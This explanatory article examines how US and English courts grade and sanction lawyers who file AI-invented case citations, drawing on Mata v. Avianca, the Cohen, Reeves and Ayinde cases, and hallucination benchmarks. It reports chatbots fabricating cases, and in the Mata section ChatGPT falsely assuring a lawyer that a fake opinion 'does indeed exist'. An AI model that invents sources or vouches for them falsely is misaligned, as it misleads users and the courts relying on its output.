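# How to scale penalties for professionals who pass on fabricated AI output

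## What happens when a professional passes on something an AI made up?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which write fluent text on almost any subject. Sometimes they present an invented source, quotation or fact as real, which is called fabricated output or, more commonly, a hallucination. It becomes a matter for courts and disciplinary bodies when a professional passes it on without checking it against an authoritative source. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court and tribunal decisions on the subject. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had recorded 2,334 decisions worldwide by 23 November 2026, although the quarterly count fell during the year. Most concern people who represent themselves, but more than 800 concern licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal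 Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Other professions have the same problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is also one of the earliest. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two New York lawyers and their firm for relying on judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

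Their client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that he said struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had only limited access to federal cases through his subscription service, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point and got general statements with no case law. When he asked for specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT produced them.

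Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases.

Six of the opinions did not exist. The one that later became notorious, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three real judges and a citation to the Federal Reporter, the standard series of federal appeal decisions. The page cited belonged to a different case. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued the opinion found no party called Varghese in its electronic records, which go back to 2010. Judge Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". The text began with a wrongful death claim, then described a different plaintiff, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight.

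Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel could not find several of the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching excerpts of the invented opinions. By then Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but neither man told the court. The first admission came on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz still wrote that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but he conceded at the June hearing that ChatGPT had been his research.

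Castel gave these later acts heavy weight. He wrote that sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable. He found bad faith because Schwartz had strong reason to suspect that cases were fake and avoided confirming it, and because LoDuca made no inquiry and lied about the vacation. If the lawyers had told the truth when Avianca or the court first raised the problem, the record "would look quite different".

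Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly. They also had to send letters to Mata and to each real judge named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing the sanctions ruling, the hearing transcript and the April filing. Castel based the amount on what would deter a repeat, and took into account the publicity, the lawyers' remorse and their clean records. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day because it was filed too late, not as a punishment.

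The fake cases kept spreading. The lawyers' defence counsel accidentally listed three of them in the first version of a brief submitted to Castel, then caught and corrected the mistake. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that after Castel attached *Varghese* to his ruling as an exhibit, the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first added the case's full text, with working links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed it within days.

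### Why language models invent sources

A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of what came before. Legal citations have a fixed format (two names, a volume, a series, a page, a court and a year), so a model can produce a correctly formatted one for almost any proposition, whether or not the case exists.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to two stages, training and testing. When the training data gives a model no way to tell true statements from false ones of the same form, some of what it generates will be false. Testing then perpetuates the errors by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing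 would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

The habit shows up in legal work. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six text-generating models 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the point of law it decided) was missing, and asked them to pick the holding from a list. In 1,670 items, the right holding was not on the list, so the correct choice was "none". The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They ran on minimal reasoning settings and several were cheap models, so stronger models might do better. But even the most cautious of the six, which was also the most accurate on the ordinary version of the task at 88%, picked a holding more than a third of the time when none was correct.

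*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two further explanations. One is a proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input, though it does not establish how many will remain. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. This is a particular problem for lawyers, who, like Schwartz, tend to ask for support for one side.

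### Five kinds of fabricated citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the fabrications in US court filings into five kinds. Some take a person much more effort to catch than others.

| Kind | Example from a court file | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | Looking up the reference in a free database, which takes seconds |
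| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case under a Westlaw number that belongs to a New York one | The same lookup, plus a comparison of the names |
| Wrong page | An Ohio court warned a lawyer who had given no page numbers (an omission, strictly, and not a false page) | A copy with the official page numbers, often behind a subscription |
| Altered quotation | A plaintiff quoted words that do not appear in the Supreme Court decision cited | Searching the full text for the exact words |
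| Misstated holding | A lawyer cited a real defamation case for a rule that the opinion does not contain | Reading the case with care |

Different kinds of fabrication often occur together. *Varghese* alone cited a case that did not exist, attached the name of a real Supreme Court decision to another case's page, attributed a quotation to a real opinion that does not contain it, and cited decisions on bankruptcy stays that never discuss such stays.

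A failed lookup is strong evidence that a citation is fake, but not proof, because free databases have gaps. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 genuine citations returned nothing on CourtListener, the free archive they used. Schwartz similarly told himself that *Varghese* might be unpublished or hard to get. That excuse fails because a Federal Reporter reference points to a printed page, and anyone who checked it would have found a different case.

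Page numbers are also tedious to check because many free copies of cases lack the official pagination, which commercial publishers supply. Even the best AI checker in the study caught only about half of the wrong page numbers. A wrong page number usually does little harm if the case itself supports the point.

A misstated holding does the most harm and is the easiest to miss, since the case is real, the name matches and the link works. Demir counts 933 matters, out of 2,203 then in Charlotin's database, in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained of invented quotations. The lawyer then filed a corrected brief that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A misstated holding is also harder to prove than most other kinds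 of fabrication, because lawyers have always stretched precedents, and a generous reading could explain a misstated holding but not a non-existent case. Castel noted that under US law a merely incorrect statement of law is not sanctionable.

### How often models do it

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT fabricates legal citations by giving eight of its models 92 drafting prompts modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. Each model had been the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 resulting citations on CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted one as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. Early models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best model of mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, fabricated 1.23%, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures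 are lower bounds because the count leaves out altered quotations and misstated holdings.

The fabrication rate per citation understates the risk to the person who signs a document. If each citation carried an independent 6.57% risk, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake. At 1.23%, the chance would be about 12%. Fabrications probably cluster in obscure topics, which would lower both figures somewhat. But newer models increase the risk by putting more citations in each document and drawing on less famous cases, which take longer to check.

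GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and later tests show large differences between models. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai statutes, found that the best models almost never invent a section of law, even from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash, a recent open-weight model, does so in 14.9% of its citations from memory, and a version with extra legal training does so in 11.1%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. The models that still invented sources at high rates, up to 23.8%, seldom or never used the tool.

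Models that rarely invent citations can still often cite the wrong law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of 5,140 citations by 15 models pointed to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right and the weakest model 23.1%. US case law can be even harder when a model works from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying authorities without a database, and 20 of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on the tasks most dependent on recall. That measure counts real but wrong cases as well as invented ones.

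The three tests use different law and different scoring, and none can simply be used to extend the ChatGPT series into 2026. Together they suggest that when a lawyer uses a current leading model with a live database, wholly invented cases are becoming uncommon and misapplied real cases are the more likely error. Specialist products have not eliminated either kind of error. Charlotin lists matters from April 2026 in which a court found fabricated cases in work done with tools from LexisNexis and with CoCounsel, an AI assistant sold to lawyers.

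### Why the person who signs answers for it

The law places the duty on the person who signs a court paper, who, unlike an AI model, can hold a licence and pay a fine. Rule 11, the federal rule that Castel applied, covers anyone who presents a paper to a US federal court. That person certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A fake opinion is not existing law. The certification also covers "later advocating" the paper, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake and leaves it in place breaks the rule again.

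Castel said that nothing in this forbids using AI, and good lawyers also take help from juniors and research services. But the signer cannot delegate the inquiry itself. LoDuca said he had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel rejected that explanation because LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and had asked him nothing. Reliance on others can be innocent, and Castel distinguished an earlier case in which a junior lawyer had relied on a client's signed statement with no reason to doubt it. Trusting a chatbot without questioning it is hard to fit within that exception. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own output is no better. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the reply was that it "does indeed exist".

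The rule also has a practical justification. If the signer skips the check, the opponent, a law clerk or the judge has to do it, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.

Courts have several possible responses and often combine them. Many stop at a warning. A court can fine the lawyer or order them to pay the other side's costs. It can strike out the brief or treat the argument as abandoned, in which case the client may lose the case. It can also refer the lawyer to the professional regulator, which can suspend or remove a licence. In one matter in April 2026, according to Charlotin, the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered doubled costs, restricted further filings and made a referral, with a bill of $17,200. LawFuel's *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* (2026) reports that New Zealand's Supreme Court has warned lawyers about possible contempt of court. Whatever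 the court does, the client can sue for malpractice. The legal news site Above the Law pointed out that Castel had not referred Mata's lawyers for discipline, but that the letter he made them send to their client amounted to a dossier of their own malpractice.

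## How is fault graded, from an honest slip to a deliberate lie?

What the professional knew when filing the document largely determines which of these responses a court can use. The same filing could come from a lawyer who believes an invented case is real, one who suspects it is fake, or one who asked a chatbot to invent it.

### Four mental states, or three

US lawyers take much of their vocabulary for blame from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code ranks four mental states. Applied to a fake citation, they are:

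- Purpose: the lawyer's conscious object is to put a false case before the court.
- Knowledge: the lawyer is aware that the case is false, whatever the reason for filing it.
- Recklessness: the lawyer "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the case is false.
- Negligence: the lawyer should be aware of that risk but is not.

A lawyer is reckless if they saw the risk and negligent if they missed it. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct in both cases, so a minor slip is not criminal fault. The Code also treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true as knowing it, unless they actually believe the opposite. This is close to what courts call wilful blindness, which means suspecting that something is false and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

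Professional discipline in the US mostly works with a shorter scale. The American Bar Association's Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions recognise only intent, knowledge and negligence, and their negligence is an ordinary lapse from reasonable care, with no need for a gross one. Most states rely on the Standards, which date from 1986 and have not changed since 1992. Long (2023), in *Imposing Lawyer Sanctions in a Post-January 6 World*, argues that they give too little guidance to produce consistent results. For false statements to a court, the starting points are these, before any aggravating or mitigating factors:

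| Mental state | Harm done or risked | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive the court | Serious injury to a party, or a significant effect on the case | Disbarment |
| Knowledge that the statement is false, with no attempt to put it right | Some injury or effect | Suspension |
| Negligence in working out whether it is false | Some injury or effect | Public reprimand |
| An isolated instance of neglect | Little or none | Private admonition |

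The table has no row for a lawyer who knew that a citation might be fake and filed it anyway. The penalty falls somewhere between a reprimand, which leaves the right to practise intact, and a suspension, which under the Standards should generally last at least six months. The definition of negligence does not settle the matter because it covers a failure to "heed" a substantial risk, and a person can fail to heed a risk either by missing it or by ignoring it. Alabama's version, *Ala. S. Att'y Discip. Section I*, describes a lawyer who "fails to be aware" of the risk, which excludes one who knew of the risk and filed anyway.

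Tribunals therefore have to assign in-between conduct to the grade above or below. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Small* (1998), a lawyer asked for private discipline, arguing that recklessness should count as negligence. The court refused and repeated its earlier view that sufficiently reckless conduct sometimes counts as knowing. A prosecutor made the opposite request to a justice of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, asking that very serious negligence be treated as recklessness and punished like an intentional act. The justice refused because negligence and recklessness are "distinct in kind and not merely in degree".

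The rules of conduct also leave it unclear whether a reckless false statement counts as a knowing one. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, the candour rule that most states have copied in some form, a lawyer must not "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a court. Moore (2010), in *Mens Rea Standards in Lawyer Disciplinary Codes*, compares it with Rule 8.2, on false statements about judges, which expressly adds "reckless disregard". The drafters evidently could have covered recklessness in Rule 3.3 if they had wanted to. Yet Moore also found a court that held that a lawyer had "knowingly" testified falsely when he recklessly stated things he was ignorant of. English barristers have less room to argue that recklessness is not covered, since their code forbids them to mislead a court either knowingly or recklessly.

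### What each power requires

Rule 11 has the lowest threshold of the main US sanctioning powers. The test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have thought the inquiry adequate, so a sincere belief in the case is no defence. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist (quoted in Hoeflich 2026, *AI & Sanctions*). Anyone who files a fake case without checking it has broken that duty.

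A breach does not always permit a penalty. When an opponent asks for sanctions, Rule 11 first gives the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the offending paper. The lawyer gets no such period when a judge raises the matter unprompted, so many courts require greater fault before they punish. The Second Circuit compares the judge's power in that situation to contempt and requires subjective bad faith. Jesse Furman (2024), a federal trial judge in Manhattan, applied that test in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*. He also required bad faith for sanctions under section 1927, a statute that makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings, and under the court's inherent power. For inherent power, he required clear and convincing evidence of a knowing falsehood, or a knowing failure to correct one, as part of "a deliberate and unconscionable scheme" to interfere with the court's work.

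The cover-up mattered so much in *Mata* because Judge Castel had raised sanctions himself, so carelessness alone was not enough. Oddly, in courts that follow the Second Circuit, a careless lawyer can avoid Rule 11 penalties altogether by withdrawing a fake case as soon as the opponent serves a sanctions motion. The opponent's motion then fails, and the judge cannot impose Rule 11 sanctions independently without finding that the lawyer acted in bad faith. The court can still refer the lawyer for discipline. In *Park*, the court referred a lawyer to its grievance panel after finding that she had apparently made no inquiry.

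In England and Wales, the main thresholds come from Victoria Sharp (2025), in *R (on the application of Frederick Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey*. Negligence is enough for a wasted costs order, and a lawyer who puts false citations before a court should expect a referral. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the person knew the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true. The most serious charge, perverting the course of justice, requires a deliberate attempt to interfere with justice and carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Sharp mentions one barrister who received 12 months for deliberately causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court, in a case that did not involve AI.

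"Lacked an honest belief" covers more than "knew", because it includes a person who does not care whether a case exists. But someone who carelessly believes that a case exists can still believe it honestly. In a case heard together with *Ayinde*, a solicitor, Abid Hussain, had filed legal research that his own client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Sharp called this a "lamentable failure" to check, but accepted that Hussain had not realised the cases were fake, so the threshold for contempt was not met.

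The standard of proof further limits which cases count as contempt, because the judge must be sure, as in a criminal trial. Sharp describes *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), in which litigants without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent appeal decision. The judge, Kerr, decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to start contempt proceedings. The litigants might have known that the summary was fake, but nobody could compel them to say who had supplied it.

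### United States v. Cohen

Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, was on supervised release after pleading guilty to tax evasion and other crimes. In November 2023 his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*), asked the court to end it early. The motion cited three appeals court decisions that did not exist.

Cohen had found the citations on Google Bard, an early chatbot that he took for a "super-charged search engine", and had emailed them to Schwartz with summaries. Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer, had earlier commented on a draft of the motion and suggested, through Cohen, that it cite some cases. Schwartz assumed the citations were hers and did not look them up. The prosecutors filed their answer without noticing anything wrong. Perry then joined the case, could not verify the citations, and told the court so.

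Furman called the filing "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but imposed no sanction. He believed Schwartz's account of the mix-up and thought Schwartz would have researched the cases had he known they came from Cohen. Perry argued that "even a quick read" should have raised suspicion. Furman answered that this would at most show extreme carelessness, and that the prosecutors had presumably read the citations too. Schwartz had also cited the fabricated cases for an uncontroversial point, that courts sometimes end supervision early, and Perry easily found real authorities for it.

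Cohen was a disbarred lawyer, but in this case he was a client entitled to trust his counsel. Furman found it surprising, given the press coverage, that Cohen had mistaken Bard for a search engine, and cited an article that described on-screen reminders that Bard could be wrong. Furman still had no basis for doubting that Cohen believed the cases were real. He wrote that knowingly handing over fakes would have been "downright irrational", since Schwartz, the prosecutors or the court would probably find out.

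*Cohen* offers only limited support for leniency over unchecked AI text, because Schwartz thought he was relying on a skilled colleague and did not know that any of the text came from AI. A lawyer who typed the prompt is a harder case.

### When a court calls it reckless

In May 2025, Matthew Reeves, a lawyer defending Alabama prison officials, revised two motions that a colleague had drafted. He saw that some points lacked enough support, asked ChatGPT for citations, and added five without checking any. One citation led to a maritime injury case. For another, the only case anyone could find with the same name was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence.

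Reeves's firm had emailed all its lawyers in June 2023 to warn that AI output could look well researched yet be "wholly inaccurate". The firm required lawyers to get written permission before using AI for research and to check the results fully. Reeves did neither, and told the court that he had known of the limits. Anna Manasco, the federal judge, called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme" and "tantamount to bad faith". She left open whether it broke Alabama's candour rule, which covers only knowing falsehoods.

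Reeves was also licensed in Oklahoma, whose Supreme Court went further in May 2026. Darby (2026), in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves*, wrote for the court that signing a document with unverified AI citations shows "a reckless disregard for the truth". The court also held that a lawyer who knowingly uses AI for citations and knowingly leaves them unchecked has knowingly made a false statement. It found a breach of the candour rule, which the Oklahoma bar's recommendation had not included.

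That last step is open to doubt, because Reeves could know that he had not checked the citations without knowing that they were false. He said that ChatGPT had given him no material errors before. To count as knowing under the Model Penal Code, he would have needed to be aware of a high probability that the cases were fake. At the 1.23% and 6.57% rates that Liu and colleagues measured, five citations would have about a 6% or 29% chance of including a fake, if the risks were independent. Either figure is a substantial risk, and an unjustifiable one when looking up a case takes seconds, but neither is a high probability. A lawyer who knew those figures and filed without checking would be reckless, but would not know from the figures alone that anything was false.

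The court could have reached the same result with sounder reasoning. By signing the motions, Reeves certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. He knew he had made none, so he knew the certification was false, whatever he believed about the cases. An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a lawyer whose unchecked citations all turned out to be real would be equally at fault.

The kind of fault each state found made little difference to the penalty. Texas named no rule that Reeves had broken. Tennessee found a lack of diligence, delay and harm to the administration of justice, while Alabama found incompetence and a breach of the candour rule. All three, like Oklahoma, publicly reprimanded or censured him. On the American Bar Association's scale, a knowing falsehood points towards suspension and a negligent one towards reprimand, so Oklahoma gave Reeves the penalty for negligence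 even though it found that he had acted knowingly. His clean record of more than twenty years and his prompt reports to the bar authorities may partly explain this, as may the court's practice of considering how other lawyers have been disciplined for similar acts.

### Has publicity turned negligence into recklessness?

Several judges have suggested that ignorance is no longer a believable excuse. Sharp wrote in 2025 that the risks of legal research with AI "are now well known". In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a Kansas patent case described by Hoeflich, Judge Julie Robinson held that a lawyer "should have been aware" of the risk and "took this risk anyway". The argument is that if every lawyer has heard that chatbots invent cases, anyone who files a chatbot's output without checking it must be knowingly taking the risk.

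Robinson's two phrases describe different mental states. A person who should have been aware of a risk is negligent, but taking the risk "anyway" implies that the person saw it. Publicity alone proves only that a reasonable lawyer would have known about the risk.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, use physics to argue that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how the technology works, so no lawyer can call it unimaginable. They model a single attention head, the component a language model uses to weigh earlier words, and show its output switching from sound law to invented cases at a calculable point. The model is deliberately simple and they chose its numerical values themselves, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but does not show how often real systems behave that way. Even if the mechanism is real, foreseeability supports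 a finding of negligence rather than recklessness. They also observe that a long run of correct answers builds the user's trust just before the fake arrives. A lawyer lulled in this way is less aware of the risk when filing, however much they have read about it, which points away from recklessness.

Defenders of a lawyer can add that someone may know that chatbots sometimes invent cases and still believe that these particular ones are real. That is a convincing reply to a charge that the lawyer knew the cases were fake. It is a weaker reply to a charge of recklessness, which requires awareness only of a risk, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend without knowing whether a lorry is coming.

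To show recklessness, then, a court needs evidence that the lawyer knew that AI tools invent sources, that this text came from one, and that nobody had checked it. Reeves had a warning from his own firm, had written the prompt himself and admitted that he had skipped the check. David Schwartz, in *Cohen*, had no idea that AI was involved. A 2026 opinion of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, concerned a lawyer whose knowledge fell between theirs. He knew that someone who was not a lawyer had supplied his case summaries, and suspected that AI had written them. He never verified them, and then told the court that the errors were immaterial. The court called this "plausibly reckless" and thought that Pennsylvania's candour rule might apply even without actual knowledge.

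Publicity makes a denial of knowledge less believable. A client who says he misunderstood Bard in 2023 is easier to believe than a litigator who says in late 2026 that he has never heard of fake citations. Courts are adding to this publicity. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit said it was explaining its disciplinary order at length to warn every lawyer who practises before it. A general warning like this is still weaker evidence than a firm's email to the individual, because the lawyer may never have read it. Publicity also cannot show that a lawyer knew where a particular paragraph came from.

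### What a fake case proves

Courts seldom have direct evidence of whether anyone checked a citation, but they can infer it from the error. A quick search exposes most non-existent cases, so when one reaches a judge, almost certainly nobody searched. Dias, the commercial court judge who referred Hussain's case, reasoned similarly. She wrote that such citations could on their face be explained only by a conscious attempt to mislead or by an unacceptable failure to verify.

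Misstating the holding of a real case is much weaker evidence that a lawyer did not check than citing a non-existent one, since a lawyer can read an opinion carefully and still misunderstand it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all lawyers check their citations, that a lookup misses 1 non-existent case in 100, and that a careful reading misses 40 misstated holdings in 100. Then 99% of the non-existent cases that reach a court would come from lawyers who had not checked, compared with 71% of the misstated holdings. The other 29% of misstated holdings would come from lawyers who had checked, so a court that treated both errors as equal proof of carelessness would wrongly blame many careful lawyers.

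Lawyers do sometimes cite a non-existent case innocently, though this is rare. A last round of AI-assisted editing may insert the fake after the citations have been checked, or a lawyer may file the wrong draft. Moore complains that courts often fail to separate negligence from inadvertence that involves no negligence. A fake citation supports a finding of negligence, but anything higher needs other evidence, because the citation does not show who failed to check it or whether that person saw the risk.

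A fabrication that is easy to detect can help the accused. Sharp noted that one of the fake authorities in Hussain's case bore the name of Dias, the judge who was to read it, so a deliberate deception "was always going to fail". Furman reasoned in the same way about Cohen. This reasoning is sound insofar as people who plan to deceive usually choose lies that are harder to catch, but it depends on someone checking, and in *Cohen* the prosecutors did not notice the fabrications.

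### One fake citation under four states of mind

Suppose a lawyer files a motion citing one case that a chatbot invented, and the other side spends an afternoon looking for it.

In the first version, she took the citation from a trusted colleague's memo, had no idea AI was involved, and did not look it up. This is negligence. In the second, she got it from the chatbot herself, knew that chatbots invent cases, and filed it unchecked because the deadline was an hour away. This is recklessness. In the third, she searched two databases, realised the case was fake, and left it in because she had no time to rewrite the argument. She acted knowingly. In the fourth, she asked the chatbot to invent a precedent that would win the motion, so her purpose was to deceive.

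| Mental state | Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | Judge acting alone, or inherent power, under the Second Circuit's test | American Bar Association starting point | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Available | Not available | Admonition or reprimand | Wasted costs and referral |
| Recklessness | Available | Doubtful | Reprimand or suspension, depending on how the tribunal rounds | The same, plus contempt if she had no honest belief in the case |
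| Knowledge | Available | Available, though inherent power also needs a deliberate scheme | Suspension | The same, plus contempt |
| Purpose | Available | Available | Disbarment, if the harm is serious | The same, plus possible prosecution for perverting the course of justice |

The Rule 11 column assumes that she did not withdraw the motion within the 21 days.

The second row is the unsettled one, and a small change in the facts can affect how a court would treat her. If she thought the case was probably real and hoped for the best, an English court would struggle to find contempt, and Furman's reasoning suggests that a New York court would see carelessness without bad faith. Manasco might well call the same conduct tantamount to bad faith, especially if her firm had warned her. If she did not care whether the case existed, she could not plead an honest belief in England, and her position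 in New York would be worse too. To tell these versions apart, a court would have to look beyond the motion to her chat history, her emails and what she says when the judge first asks.

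## When must the professional pay the other side's costs?

In all four versions of that story, the opponent spent an afternoon looking for a case that does not exist. In England the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal bill, while in the United States each side normally pays its own. Either way, unless the court makes the lawyer pay personally, one of the clients would pay for that afternoon, and the clients usually had no part in the mistake.

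### The wasted costs test

In England and Wales, section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows a court to order a lawyer to pay "wasted costs", which are costs a party incurred because of an "improper, unreasonable or negligent act or omission" by a lawyer or a lawyer's employee. Wasted costs also include money the party had already spent, if the lawyer's later conduct makes it unreasonable to expect the party to bear it. Parliament adopted this wording in 1990, when it extended the power to barristers.

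The main guidance is the Court of Appeal's *Ridehalgh v Horsefield & Anor* (1994), in which Thomas Bingham and two other judges decided six cases together. A judge should ask three questions in order:

1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. If so, did that conduct cause the applicant unnecessary cost?
3. If so, is it just in all the circumstances to make the lawyer pay some or all of it?

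The categories of improper, unreasonable and negligent conduct overlap. Improper conduct includes any significant breach of a substantial duty in a professional code. Conduct is unreasonable if it has no reasonable explanation. Negligence means falling below ordinary competence, and the applicant must show an error that no reasonably well-informed and competent lawyer would have made.

Citing a non-existent case easily fits this description, but misreading real law may not. In the dispute that gave *Ridehalgh* its name, solicitors for a landlord and his tenants had agreed to fight the case on a fundamentally wrong reading of the housing statutes. The Court of Appeal declined to call them negligent, because both had consulted textbooks and the legislation was so obscure that the trial judge had complained she could not understand it. A lawyer who reads a difficult opinion and misstates its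 holding could use the same defence, but not one who cites a non-existent case, since there was no opinion to read.

Under the second question, the order can cover only costs that the conduct caused. Bingham's court suggested that if a lawyer behaved badly but wasted nobody's money, the matter should go to a disciplinary body instead. So if the opponent misses a fake citation and a judge's assistant finds it, the court may have no costs to award, however blameworthy the lawyer was.

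Under the third question, a judge can decide that an order is not worth the trouble. Bingham's court had heard of one wasted costs application that had already lasted seven days, two more than the hearing it arose from, and was only about half finished. One side had spent more than £40,000 on it. *The Wasted Costs Jurisdiction* (2001), a review of the reported cases in the *Modern Law Review*, found that such inquiries very often cost far more than the sums in dispute. Fake citations should cost less to argue about than most misconduct, because a search can show whether a case exists.

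Only the client can waive the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications, so an accused lawyer may be unable to reveal who gave what advice or instructions. Under *Ridehalgh*, judges must give the lawyer the benefit of any resulting doubt.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

Frederick Ayinde, who was homeless and had chronic kidney disease, went to court because the London Borough of Haringey would not house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in training. In August 2024 she drafted his legal grounds for Haringey Law Centre, a charity, and cited five cases that do not exist. The citation for one of them, *El Gendi*, used the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house him during the review, when the Act provides only that it "may".

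The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later he wrote that they did not exist. The law centre replied on 5 March, calling the problem "cosmetic errors" that were "easily explained" but refusing to explain them. The council applied for wasted costs two days later.

Judge Ritchie ruled on that application in the High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey told him that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of what they decided, and had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into her document. Ritchie rejected this because nobody can photocopy a case that does not exist. He could not determine whether she had used AI because she had not given evidence on oath. But he found that she had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", which was improper and unreasonable.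 He thought it would also be negligent if she had copied them from an AI tool without checking them. A court can therefore order wasted costs without knowing where a fabrication came from.

On causation, Ritchie held that the council had acted properly in raising the matter, asking for an explanation and applying for costs when it got none. On justice, he had to weigh the council's own behaviour, because it had ignored court orders so thoroughly that he had barred it from defending the claim. He still decided that the lawyers' conduct was bad enough to justify a costs order.

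The council had billed £5,147. Some of that was for a separate application it had lost, so Ritchie allowed £4,000 and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

Ayinde had effectively won, since the council was now housing him, and Ritchie had already ordered it to pay £13,500 towards his legal costs. Ritchie now took £2,000 off Forey's part, reasoning that the council should not pay full price for a document containing fake citations, and £5,000 off the law centre's part to mark its involvement. Together, the two rulings cut the council's net liability to the other side from £13,500 to £2,500. The £4,000 repaid the council for work that the fake cases had caused. The £5,000 did not correspond to any expense of the council's, and was in substance a fine paid to an opponent that had itself broken the court's orders.

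### What the higher court added

Ritchie's referral brought the lawyers before Victoria Sharp and a second judge in May 2025 for a Hamid hearing, where lawyers must explain a suspected breach of their duties to the court. By then the legal team's internal emails were no longer confidential, and they showed that Forey had drafted the "cosmetic errors" reply. Ritchie had thought the paralegal who sent it was its author, but she had only changed "I" and "me" to "we", on her supervisor's instructions. The High Court of Justice cleared her of all fault. Bingham's court had feared mistakes like Ritchie's when it warned judges about confidential material.

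Sharp's judgment lists a court's powers, from public criticism through costs orders, wasted costs, striking out the case and referral to a regulator, up to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It then gives seven factors that are likely to affect the choice:

- the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards;
- how the false material came to be put before the court;
- whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation;
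- what the lawyer did to limit the damage;
- the time and money that other parties spent, and the resources the court used;
- the effect on the underlying case;
- the general aim of dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost.

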